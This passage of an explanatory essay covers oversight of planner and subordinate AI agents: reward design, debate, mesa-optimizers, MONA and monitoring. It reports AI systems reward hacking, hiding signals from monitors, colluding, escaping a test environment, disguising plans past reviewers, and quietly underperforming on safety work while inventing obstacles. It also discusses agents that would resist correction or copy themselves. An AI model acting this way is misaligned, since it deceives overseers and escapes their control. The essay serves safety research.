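Suppose even the best policy misses a goal 5% of the time. The allowance for improvement shrinks as the subordinate learns, but the planner keeps subtracting κ times the miss rate, which is 5 points when κ is 100. A subtask that earns 6 points then appears to earn about 1, even if the misses do no harm. The planner may drop the best subtask for a worse one that never misses. Testing subgoals, as Levy and colleagues do, would reveal the miss rate, but someone would still have to adjust the estimate. A looser goal, such as stopping anywhere within a metre of the target, is easier to reach but allows more exit states, some of which may be bad for the next subtask.

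### Goals that aren't worth reaching

The guarantee compares the system only with the best it could do using the same goal function. In the room with two doors, κ helps if the planner can set "the far door" as a goal, because the robot then takes the 9-step route. If the goal function allows only the near door, a system that takes 15 steps has no regret.

Yan and Lipton partly solve this by starting with several candidate goal functions. The system trains with each, keeps an optimistic estimate of how well each could perform, and gives more episodes to the most promising. Over time, its average result approaches that of the best candidate. For instance, it could learn whether an essay works better when the planner sets one goal per argument or one per paragraph. But someone still has to supply a good candidate, and the person rating the work has to rate what the bad ones produce too. Yan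 and Lipton leave learning new goal functions to future research.

The justification for assuming a good goal function is that people already know how to divide many kinds of work. Writers make outlines, for example, and programmers divide code into functions. A language model can probably imitate these familiar divisions. The assumption is weakest for tasks nobody has done before, which are also the tasks where people would most like a planner's help.

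### When short pieces are hard to judge

Short pieces of work aren't always easy to judge. In the essay example, the state includes everything written so far, so the rating of the fifth argument can depend on the other four. A person who reads only the fifth may give full marks to an argument that contradicts the second. Reading all five would use up the attention that rating short pieces was meant to save, and reading a summary would make the rating depend on whoever wrote the summary.

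In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing a task often leaves pieces that experts still can't judge reliably. They consider AI agents that do safety research and then estimate whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One subtask might be deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to another model. Experts may disagree about the answer even though the question is short, and a mistake could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Dividing the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question whether this is true for much of alignment research.

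They also point out that correct ratings of the pieces can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose five studies support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is only 0.03%. If all five depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance may be close to 20%. Agents trained on the same data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

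Yan and Lipton's theorem doesn't have this problem, because average losses add up whether or not the mistakes are related. But it applies only when the value of the whole is the sum of the points for its parts. That assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot that loses a point for each step, but not for a safety assessment, where one shared mistake can make five careful studies worthless.

### Dividing a task so that nobody can find the fault

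A planner can also divide a task in a way that makes it harder to judge. Researchers have studied this problem closely in AI debate, where two AI systems argue about an answer and break their disagreement into smaller and smaller claims until a person can settle one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can divide an easy question into subclaims that are too hard to check. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a mistake, but neither can find it. Such obfuscated arguments had appeared in earlier experiments.

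In their protocol, one system, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither system can locate a fault, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a mistake so well that nobody can find it. The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

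The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent subclaims all being true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is only 37% likely. Few people can tell 99% confidence from 99.9%. An honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, in which small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability.

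These guarantees cover yes-or-no questions with checkable proofs, so they don't apply directly to reward functions. But they do suggest a test for how a planner divides a task. If the whole task succeeds only when many pieces are rated very precisely, a person with limited attention probably can't supervise it, and the planner should divide the task differently.

### Where people spend their attention

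People often supervise AI agents by keeping each run short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. People were the main evaluators for 74% of the systems.

Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review, which a designer who compares only accuracy would not expect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 1,000 tasks, the first system would need 96 more reviews.

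Cheaper reviewers can also handle some of the work first. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a healthcare system that sends each case to a level of AI reviewers suited to its complexity, with levels modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. The lower levels caught up to 24% of individual agents' errors before they could compound, and removing those levels reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tested. This is some evidence that a hierarchy can dampen mistakes, as Leike and colleagues hoped, although the lower levels still left most of the errors for the higher levels to find.

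## Keeping subordinate agents narrow

A subordinate agent is easier to check if it does only its subtask. Designers usually try to ensure this by giving each agent its own goal, but this can also lead an agent to work against the rest of the system. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with an agent that builds houses and creates another agent to build the stairs. If the new agent cares only about stairs, it may use up the timber meant for the roof or build a staircase that leaves no room for the kitchen.

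Demski and Garrabrant see three sources of conflict between a system and its parts: subgoals, pointers and search. Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it, but each subgoal leaves out most of the task. An agent too small to represent the whole goal needs a pointer to it, such as a score, and may then pursue the score instead of the goal. When people don't know how to design part of a system, they search for something that works, and what they find may have a goal that nobody chose.

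### Subgoals with limits

The stairs agent should value stairs only as part of a house. Giving it the whole goal of building a house could achieve this, but the system would then contain two agents with that goal, and dividing the task would have saved nothing. A designer can instead give it part of the larger goal, like the bonus for leaving a room by the better door, but each addition gives the agent more to learn.

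The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the conflict has to arise. In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an earlier online version of the argument, Shah pointed out that it assumes agents with long-term goals. A person writing a blog post aims to write a good post and rarely thinks about any larger purpose, yet doesn't spend a year perfecting every sentence. Shah suggested that an agent could pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a limited set of actions, or with only normal strategies.

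For the stairs agent, this could mean two days of work, no access to the roof timber, and only staircase designs that builders already use. But the agent can still do a lot of damage in two days, somebody has to realize in advance that the roof timber needs protecting, and allowing only familiar designs rules out better new ones.

Jessica Taylor's quantilization (2015) is a procedure for limiting an agent's strategies. The agent draws plans from a source that people trust, such as the plans builders normally follow, ranks them by the written reward, and picks one at random from the top tenth. This makes any given plan at most ten times as likely as it was in the source. If one normal plan in 100,000 leads to a collapse, at most one in 10,000 of the agent's choices will. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan has no such protection, because the plan that leads to a collapse may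 score best. Farquhar and colleagues note that the right fraction and the right source of plans are hard to choose.

### Doing the work or appearing to do it

Demski and Garrabrant ask how one part of a system can request X from another without rewarding it for convincing the system that it has done X. In their example, one part of an agent forms beliefs about the world, and the other acts and uses those beliefs to measure its own success. If the acting part becomes much more capable, deceiving the other part may be easier than changing the world. Shah replied that the part that forms beliefs is easy to fool in this example because it can't see what the acting part does. In a two-level system, this suggests sending the planner a record of the subordinate's actions as well as its results. Another approach, decoupled feedback, collects evidence that the agent's situation can't affect.

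Punishing deception doesn't necessarily prevent it. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, argues that a learning agent can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose weak joints save the stairs agent 3 points of effort, and an inspector deducts 10 points for them. If the inspector checks half the staircases at random, the average deduction is 5 points, so weak joints lower the agent's average score by 2 and it learns to make strong ones. But if the agent can tell which staircases the inspector will check, it can make strong joints on those and weak joints on the rest, gaining 3 points on each unchecked staircase. A larger penalty won't help, because the inspector never finds a weak joint.

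Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that learns somewhat like a human brain, and expects such an agent to end up looking for chances to misbehave undetected. The arithmetic also applies to much simpler agents if something they observe predicts the inspections.

### When one part outgrows another

Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to scale if it still works, or fails harmlessly, when its parts become more or less capable. One test is to imagine that an agent fully maximised its reward. Another is to imagine that it learned its goal only approximately, since a system that is safe with the exact goal may be dangerous with an approximation of it.

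A system is robust to relative scale if it doesn't rely on its parts being similarly capable. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake examples, such as images, and another tries to detect them. If either gets too strong relative to the other, training can fail for lack of a useful signal to learn from. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with intelligent parts shouldn't depend on outsmarting them, unless there is a strong explanation of why it always can.

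The balance shifted this way when Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to evade its tampering detector, and when training made Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader less reliable.

In systems like Eureka, the subordinate is much narrower than the planner. A large language model writes rewards for a small network that moves a robot's joints, and that network cannot work out how the planner judges it. This difference disappears when the planner and the subordinate are copies of the same language model.

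A commenter asked how the part that forms beliefs could ever be too strong. Garrabrant answered that an extremely capable part that aimed for accurate beliefs might accept some errors to gain influence, then use it to make the world more predictable. Garrabrant considered this unrealistic and thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in some arbitrary direction.

### Restricting what an agent can affect

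The commenter nostalgebraist objected that engineers already handle many problems of this kind without new theory. One of nostalgebraist's machine learning models only chose which items from a list to show a user. Even if a superhuman AI replaced it, not much could go wrong as long as it could still only choose from the same list. With ten harmless items and room for three, for example, there are only 120 possible outputs, and the worst is an unhelpful selection.

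David Manheim replied that this doesn't solve the original problem, because a part that can't receive the full goal still has an underspecified goal, however clever or simple the part is. He also gave the example of a self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour usually injures or kills. A part whose only goal is accurate knowledge would have a reason to test this, and the reason not to comes from the rest of the car's purpose.

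Narrowing an agent's output limits the damage a wrong goal can do, but it doesn't correct the goal. The protection is strong for a program that picks from a list and much weaker for an agent that types commands into a computer. It also depends on how the output is used, since even a yes-or-no output can do harm if it decides whether someone gets a loan.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that very capable AI can consist of many services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or developing another service, instead of a single general agent. An agent with an open-ended goal has reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. A translation service that has to finish by noon and within a budget gains nothing from running past noon, and using extra resources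 counts against it.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares the arrangement to a large human project. Several models propose competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems then carry out parts of the chosen plan with fixed authority and budgets, while monitors look for problems. This divides the planner's job as well as the work below it. Drexler expects these components to have trouble colluding because their roles are opposed, and he concludes that the whole system can be trustworthy even if no single component is.

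In *Comments on CAIS*, a reply to Drexler's report, Ngo (2019) doubts that services can be both safe and competitive. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something as good as a unified agent. Some tasks are also hard to divide. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing the reply, and couldn't see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. Many tasks draw on the same abilities, so it is efficient to merge the services that do them.

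Ngo also expects companies to remove people who no longer improve the result. If an AI's strategic advice is better than the chief executive's, the company may connect the AI directly to the systems that carry out its plans and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. A system of services also needs something to combine the services for new tasks, and combining them may take broad knowledge and very long plans. That job is much harder to limit in scope than translation, and it raises the question of the planner's own goals.

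Events since 2019 have partly supported each side. Companies build systems from many components, but one language model can now plan, write reward code, operate a computer and grade the result. When such a model acts as a subordinate, only its instructions, permissions and time limit keep it narrow, and it may have every ability its planner has.

The evidence on collusion is also mixed. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game in which two language models could profit by taking turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of coordinating, including a code in which an opening bid of 0.0001 meant a high spending limit and 0.01 meant a low one. They never settled on any of these, but Farquhar and colleagues think this was probably because of problems with the training setup.

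In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through unsanctioned message boards.

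### When training produces an optimizer

A planner writes only the reward function for a subordinate, and training then searches for a policy that scores well. Most such policies are probably collections of learned responses, but some might themselves search for ways to reach a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes this possibility, calling the training process the base optimizer and a policy that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer.

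Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks make this more likely. Suppose an agent on a 5-by-5 grid has to reach one of 20 possible targets. There are at most 500 combinations of position and target, so the policy can be a table of 500 moves. But if each of the 40 borders between neighbouring squares may have a wall, and the walls change every episode, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible layouts. No table could cover them all, but a short route-finding procedure could, so training favours a policy that plans.

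Training on more varied grids is the standard remedy for an agent that has learned to go to the corner instead of the goal square, but it also favours an agent that searches. If that agent still has the wrong goal, it will be better at reaching that goal when conditions change.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why a learned optimizer's goal may be wrong. The optimizer has to be useful on the training examples, or training would not have selected it. But it also has to simplify the problem, because repeating the whole original search would gain nothing. Its goal therefore tends to be a good rule of thumb. If the training process selects for making pizza, the optimizer may end up with a goal of kneading dough, which leads to the same behaviour during training.

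A sufficiently capable optimizer might also work out that it is in training. It could then score well to survive selection, and pursue its own goal once it sees signs that training has ended. Researchers call this a treacherous turn. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding it. Running 10,000 test episodes will almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs at random once in 1,000 episodes, but not one that occurs only after deployment. Simulating the end of training many times might help, but only if the agent found the simulations convincing.

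Demski and Garrabrant use a simple model to show how hard it is to establish trust by testing alone. In the model, a program should print only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Among all programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. To be certain that an unknown program of that length is safe, a tester has to watch it run for longer than the slowest program takes to print its first 0.

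This waiting time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Among Turing machines (simple theoretical computers) that eventually stop, the longest run is 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 with five. This is a worst case among all possible programs, and a trained robot controller is very unlikely to resemble it. Still, it is a reason to prefer small policies, which have less room for a hidden exception.

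The designer could also avoid agents by searching over stair designs instead of training something to build stairs. This works if the search produces a drawing that people can inspect. For harder problems, the search may have to produce a program, and a powerful enough search over programs could again find one that is itself an optimizer.

The main precedent for agents pursuing goals other than the one they were optimized for is biological. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception. Byrnes gives an example within a single brain. Many people avoid addictive drugs they have never tried, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to them. These cases involve creatures that model themselves and the world in detail, so they are better evidence about large language models than about narrow controllers.

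### MONA: ending the reward after one step

Shah suggested a time limit for subgoals in 2018, and was later the senior author of MONA, the method from Farquhar and colleagues that builds such a limit into training. Instead of the total of all its rewards, an agent trained with MONA maximises only

r_now + r_approval

where r_now is the immediate reward for a step and r_approval is an overseer's judgment of how much the step will help later.

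Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as a trick that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step. The result also covers only what training rewards, so a language model might still carry out a multi-step hack because of habits it acquired earlier.

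In the programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each problem and then code to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it. The model earned up to 1 point for the share of tests its code passed and lost 0.002 points for each character of code. The rating for correct tests counted for relatively little.

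When asked to sort a list after about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its code returned the list unchanged, which passed every test. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, or 0.016 points. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list.

Ordinary training credited the easy tests with the points that the code earned later. Under MONA, correct tests earned the same reward whether they were easy or hard, so training gave the model no incentive to make them easier or more thorough. Its more varied tests presumably came from habits it had before training.

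In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's income and expenses predicted the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. An agent that decided honestly, without using nationality, could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, so it had to be using nationality, even though the monitor that read its summaries gave it an average penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To write a negative summary of a fairly good application, this model sometimes pointed out that there was no credit history, though none of the applications included one.

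The model doesn't seem to have hidden its signals to evade the monitor. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, but it still communicated nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, allowed tricks that took more steps. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. Suppose pushing in one box takes 8 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 20. The intended behaviour then earns 0.92 and cheating earns 1.80, so an agent that plans far enough ahead learns to cheat. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the game so that blocking the camera required more boxes, agents could safely plan further ahead. They also used MONA to retrain an agent that had started out cheating every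 time.

In this last result, an agent that already knew the trick stopped using it once it no longer increased its reward, which suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always collect less of the written reward than one trained on the total. In the loan experiment, it earned 0.4 out of a possible 1, as intended. In practice, a designer often can't tell whether the forgone reward would have come from cheating or from a good idea that nobody understood.

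The standard example of such an idea is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so the move would have been hard to teach with MONA.

How much performance is lost with MONA depends on how well the overseer can predict future reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval perfectly reflects what the best policy could earn from each state. If the approval reflects what a human expert would earn instead, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the best action assuming the expert will take over afterwards. Without approval, agents in the Camera Dropbox environment had to plan further ahead before they could do the task.

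Better predictions can also bring the problem back. An overseer might ask a prediction market how well a loan summary will support correct decisions. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the predicted score was high. In a two-level system, the planner may be the overseer, in which case its subordinates are only as safe as its judgment.

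The evidence for MONA comes from a small grid world and two tasks with two steps each. In January 2025, eighteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

### Setting limits and noticing when an agent outgrows them

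These limits work best in combination, because each leaves different gaps. Each also has a sign that it no longer holds:

| Limit | How to set it | Sign that the agent has outgrown it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | End the reward with the subtask and clear the agent's memory | It takes steps that help only in a later subtask |
| Outputs | Use fixed fields instead of free text, and block access to tests and logs | Its output depends on a fact that it shouldn't use |
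| Strategies | Choose among plans that people already use | It scores more than the intended method can |
| Relative strength | Use a checker that is clearly better at the task than the agent | Its score rises while results on a hidden test fall |
| Contact | Give agents no shared files or messages | Its behaviour depends on which other agents are running |

The score limit is the easiest sign to use when somebody can calculate it, as in the loan experiment. It is harder to find for real tasks, because nobody knows exactly how much the permitted facts can predict.

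A designer who suspects that an agent is using a particular fact can test this directly by changing only that fact. Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationality on each loan application and changed nothing else, including the recorded right answer. A model that ignored nationality would keep the same score, while one that relied only on nationality would fall from 1 to −1. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA barely changed.

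Another test is to give an agent's intermediate work to an untrained model. If only the agent can make good use of the work, the work may contain a private code. During ordinary training, the loan model's decisions gradually became better than those an untrained model made from the same summaries. But the model trained with MONA had a similar advantage, because it had learned to make better decisions from honest summaries. The test therefore needs to be combined with other evidence.

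Designers should also keep some monitors out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing malicious software, which a simple scanner would probably catch. If training penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. A monitor that only alerts people doesn't directly train the agent to evade it. But if the designers keep retraining until an agent passes, they are still selecting for agents that the monitor can't catch.

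## Checking the planner itself

Keeping subordinate agents narrow makes them less likely to pursue goals of their own, but it doesn't change the planner's goals or judgment. Suppose a planner runs a warehouse through 100 narrow agents that drive carts, lift boxes and read labels. None of them could plan a theft or cover up a fault, because each responds only to what matters for its own subtask. But the planner writes all 100 reward functions, reads all the reports and decides what to change.

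Moving the risk to the planner lets people examine one capable system instead of 100, and they can read much of its work as code or text. But the planner can repeat a mistake. Suppose each of 100 reward functions has a 2% chance of leaving out the penalty for hitting people. If the omissions are independent, about two agents will be dangerous, and operators can withdraw them. If the omissions all come from a single flaw in the planner, there is a 98% chance that no agent is dangerous and a 2% chance that all 100 are.

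Restricting the planner may not help either. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a limit on an agent doesn't necessarily apply to the agents it creates. For example, a planner with no internet access and one hour of computing time could train a subordinate that uses the internet for a week, without breaking either limit itself. Designers can count the subordinate's computing time against the planner's budget, but they can't always give the planner and its subordinates the same permissions, because a subordinate may need something the planner lacks, such as control of a robot arm. Someone other than the planner then has to approve each new permission.

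### Letting users tune the reward

Another way to check a planner is to let users correct its rewards as they see the results. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents should learn from measurable events, such as exam results or a change in heart rate, because an agent that learns only from experts' opinions can't discover strategies the experts undervalue. A neural network would combine the measurements into a reward, and the user's feedback would train that network to keep the agent working towards the user's goal. The network does the planner's job, though it adjusts a formula instead of writing code.

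One of their examples is a user who wants to get fitter. Suppose the reward for a day is

w₁ × (steps / 1,000) + w₂ × hours of sleep

and both weights start at 1. A day with 10,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep earns 16 points, while a day with 7,000 steps and 8 hours earns 15, so the agent recommends the longer walk. The user complains of being tired, and the network raises w₂ to 2. The two days now earn 22 and 23 points, so the agent changes its advice. A single complaint has changed what the agent will learn from every later day, which is why Silver and Sutton expect a little human feedback to guide a lot of autonomous learning.

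Silver and Sutton also expect a safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth to make them. They think that in such a case the network could change the reward as soon as people showed concern. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set for each other when somebody exploits them, and acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

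### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that this kind of correction won't make such AI safe, because a capable agent can fake the measurements. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. A day with 100,000 fake steps and 6 hours of sleep would then earn 112 points, while a day with 7,000 real steps and 8 hours of sleep would still earn 23. The network can make the real day score higher only by cutting w₁ below about 0.04. Walking 7,000 steps is then worth less than a third of a point, compared with 16 points for 8 hours of sleep, so the agent has almost no reason to encourage walking. If the reward depends mostly on sleep, the agent could drug the user to make them sleep longer.

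Byrnes imagines a network that sets weights for 100 such measurements. If every combination of weights would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something harmful, it doesn't matter how well the network chooses among them. Making the feedback itself the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could then increase its reward by pressuring or manipulating the user.

Developers currently deal with bad rewards by watching the agent, switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing profitable systems, until an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent could behave well until it had copied itself to another computer, and by then it would be too late to change its reward.

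A cart driver in the warehouse can't do any of this, because its actions only move the cart. The objections apply to an agent that can act broadly and benefits from misleading people, which in a two-level system is more likely to be the planner. Byrnes is also writing about future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Language models get much of their behaviour from human writing, so Byrnes accepts their apparent kindness as some evidence that they are safe. That evidence gets weaker as developers add more reinforcement learning.

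### Replies to Byrnes

One reader suggested Silver could reply that developers will have time to fix the reward before any AI can do catastrophic harm. Silver and Sutton give this some support in their paper, where they point out that real-world trials, such as drug tests, take time and may slow AI's self-improvement. Byrnes answered that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution.

Another reader argued that developers will have to solve much of the problem anyway. An AI that produces convincing but useless papers and code isn't worth much, so its abilities might stop improving until somebody fixed its rewards. Byrnes replied that people can avoid this by withholding the reward until they are sure of the result. Someone who asks an AI to earn a billion dollars can check that the money is in the bank before pressing a reward button. Byrnes expects this to work until the AI can seize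 the button. But it wouldn't work for research on making AI safe, where people can't reliably tell whether an argument is right. Byrnes points out that the field's experts have disagreed for years, so some of them must find wrong arguments convincing.

A third reader doubted that an agent would learn to coerce people, since it would get its early feedback while it was too weak to try. The reader thought it would more likely learn some strange substitute for approval that led to unpredictable behaviour later. Byrnes compared the agent to a chess program that first learns that losing its queen is bad. A good program keeps exploring and eventually learns when to sacrifice the queen, and a capable agent would likewise discover what it could gain by coercion.

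None of these replies provides a reward that would be safe for a planner that can anticipate its own correction. Byrnes thinks such a reward probably exists, but nobody has found it. For current systems, the reward button is the most useful part of the discussion. If people can eventually see whether a planner's work succeeded, they can judge the planner by its results. Otherwise they need another way to test its judgment.

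### Easy subtasks and flattering measures

A planner can produce misleading results without the scheming Byrnes describes. Suppose its score is the share of subtasks its agents complete. It could divide "open the door" into facing the door, walking to it, touching the handle and turning the handle. If an agent does everything except turn the handle, the planner scores 75% even though the door is still shut.

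Comparing success rates on the subtasks and the whole task exposes this. If five subtasks each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole task should succeed about 77% of the time. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, the subtasks leave out something important or don't fit together. A designer can also run an untrained agent on each subtask. If that agent usually succeeds, the subtask is probably too easy to be worth setting.

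The planner can also choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. Suppose it changes a reward in a way that doesn't affect the agent's performance, then checks ten independent measures of that performance, each with a random error of about 1 point (one standard deviation). On average, the best of the ten will show an improvement of about 1.5 points. If the planner reports only that measure and concludes that the change helped, it will be wrong even though the reported number is correct.

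### AI researchers that design training

Some AI agents already have these opportunities to mislead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small language models. For each kind, five Opus agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

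Chen and colleagues designed the total score so that an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one easy benchmark. For each benchmark, they calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The total score is the geometric mean of these shares (for three shares, the cube root of their product). A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0, so it scores below a method that closes 40% on all three (40% by either average).

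For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random error, the top scorer would look more than 2.5 standard deviations better than it really was.

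Like the designer in Agent², the agents did much of a planner's job, but people chose the ten problems and the benchmarks. The study is good evidence that a planner can find effective training methods when it has a trustworthy measure of success, but it doesn't show whether a planner can write such a measure.

Despite the precautions, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automatic reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so this check might not catch a more determined planner.

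In an early test on a much larger model, the planner was slightly less capable than the model it was training. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours raised Opus's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet had used the same audit to choose its data, so the comparison may overstate how well the training works on behaviour that the audit doesn't cover.

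### Judging work that is hard to score

A planner that sets its own direction must also decide which problems are worth working on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a similar skill by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

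The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The 60% could be luck. If the pairs were independent, a model that guessed would match at least 55 of the 92 choices only about 4% of the time, but with 20 such models, the chance that at least one did this well would be about 54%.

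Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran TASTE in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

Baig and colleagues had no objective answers, so they compared the models' choices with researchers' opinions. They estimate that researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable had little chance to reason and couldn't search the web. Choosing a proposal resembles choosing a subtask, but the models didn't have to write a specification or learn from what happened next.

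Other tests suggest that models design studies better than they choose what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged about 51% on choices between research directions. They averaged 58% on one set of engineering choices and 36% on another, so research choices weren't always harder than engineering ones.

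The results are better when the model can learn from experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), a model designs experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them and reports back. The best model outperformed human experts. Of these tests, this one most resembles a planner with a subordinate, although the coding agent follows instructions instead of training on a reward.

### Doing worse without saying so

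A planner may also be able to do a task well and quietly choose not to. OpenAI reported a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). After its staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as work to make AI more capable, but about 10% when they were described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap.

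OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, for example, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Its monitors missed most of the behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra wasn't writing rewards for other agents in these tasks, but a planner with similar doubts could write careful rewards for work it approves of and poor ones for work it doesn't. The second kind of work would then look harder in the reports. An auditor can test for this by changing only the stated purpose of a task, as Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each loan application. To distinguish a difference between 10% and 16% from random variation, the auditor would need roughly 250 independent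 graded items under each description.

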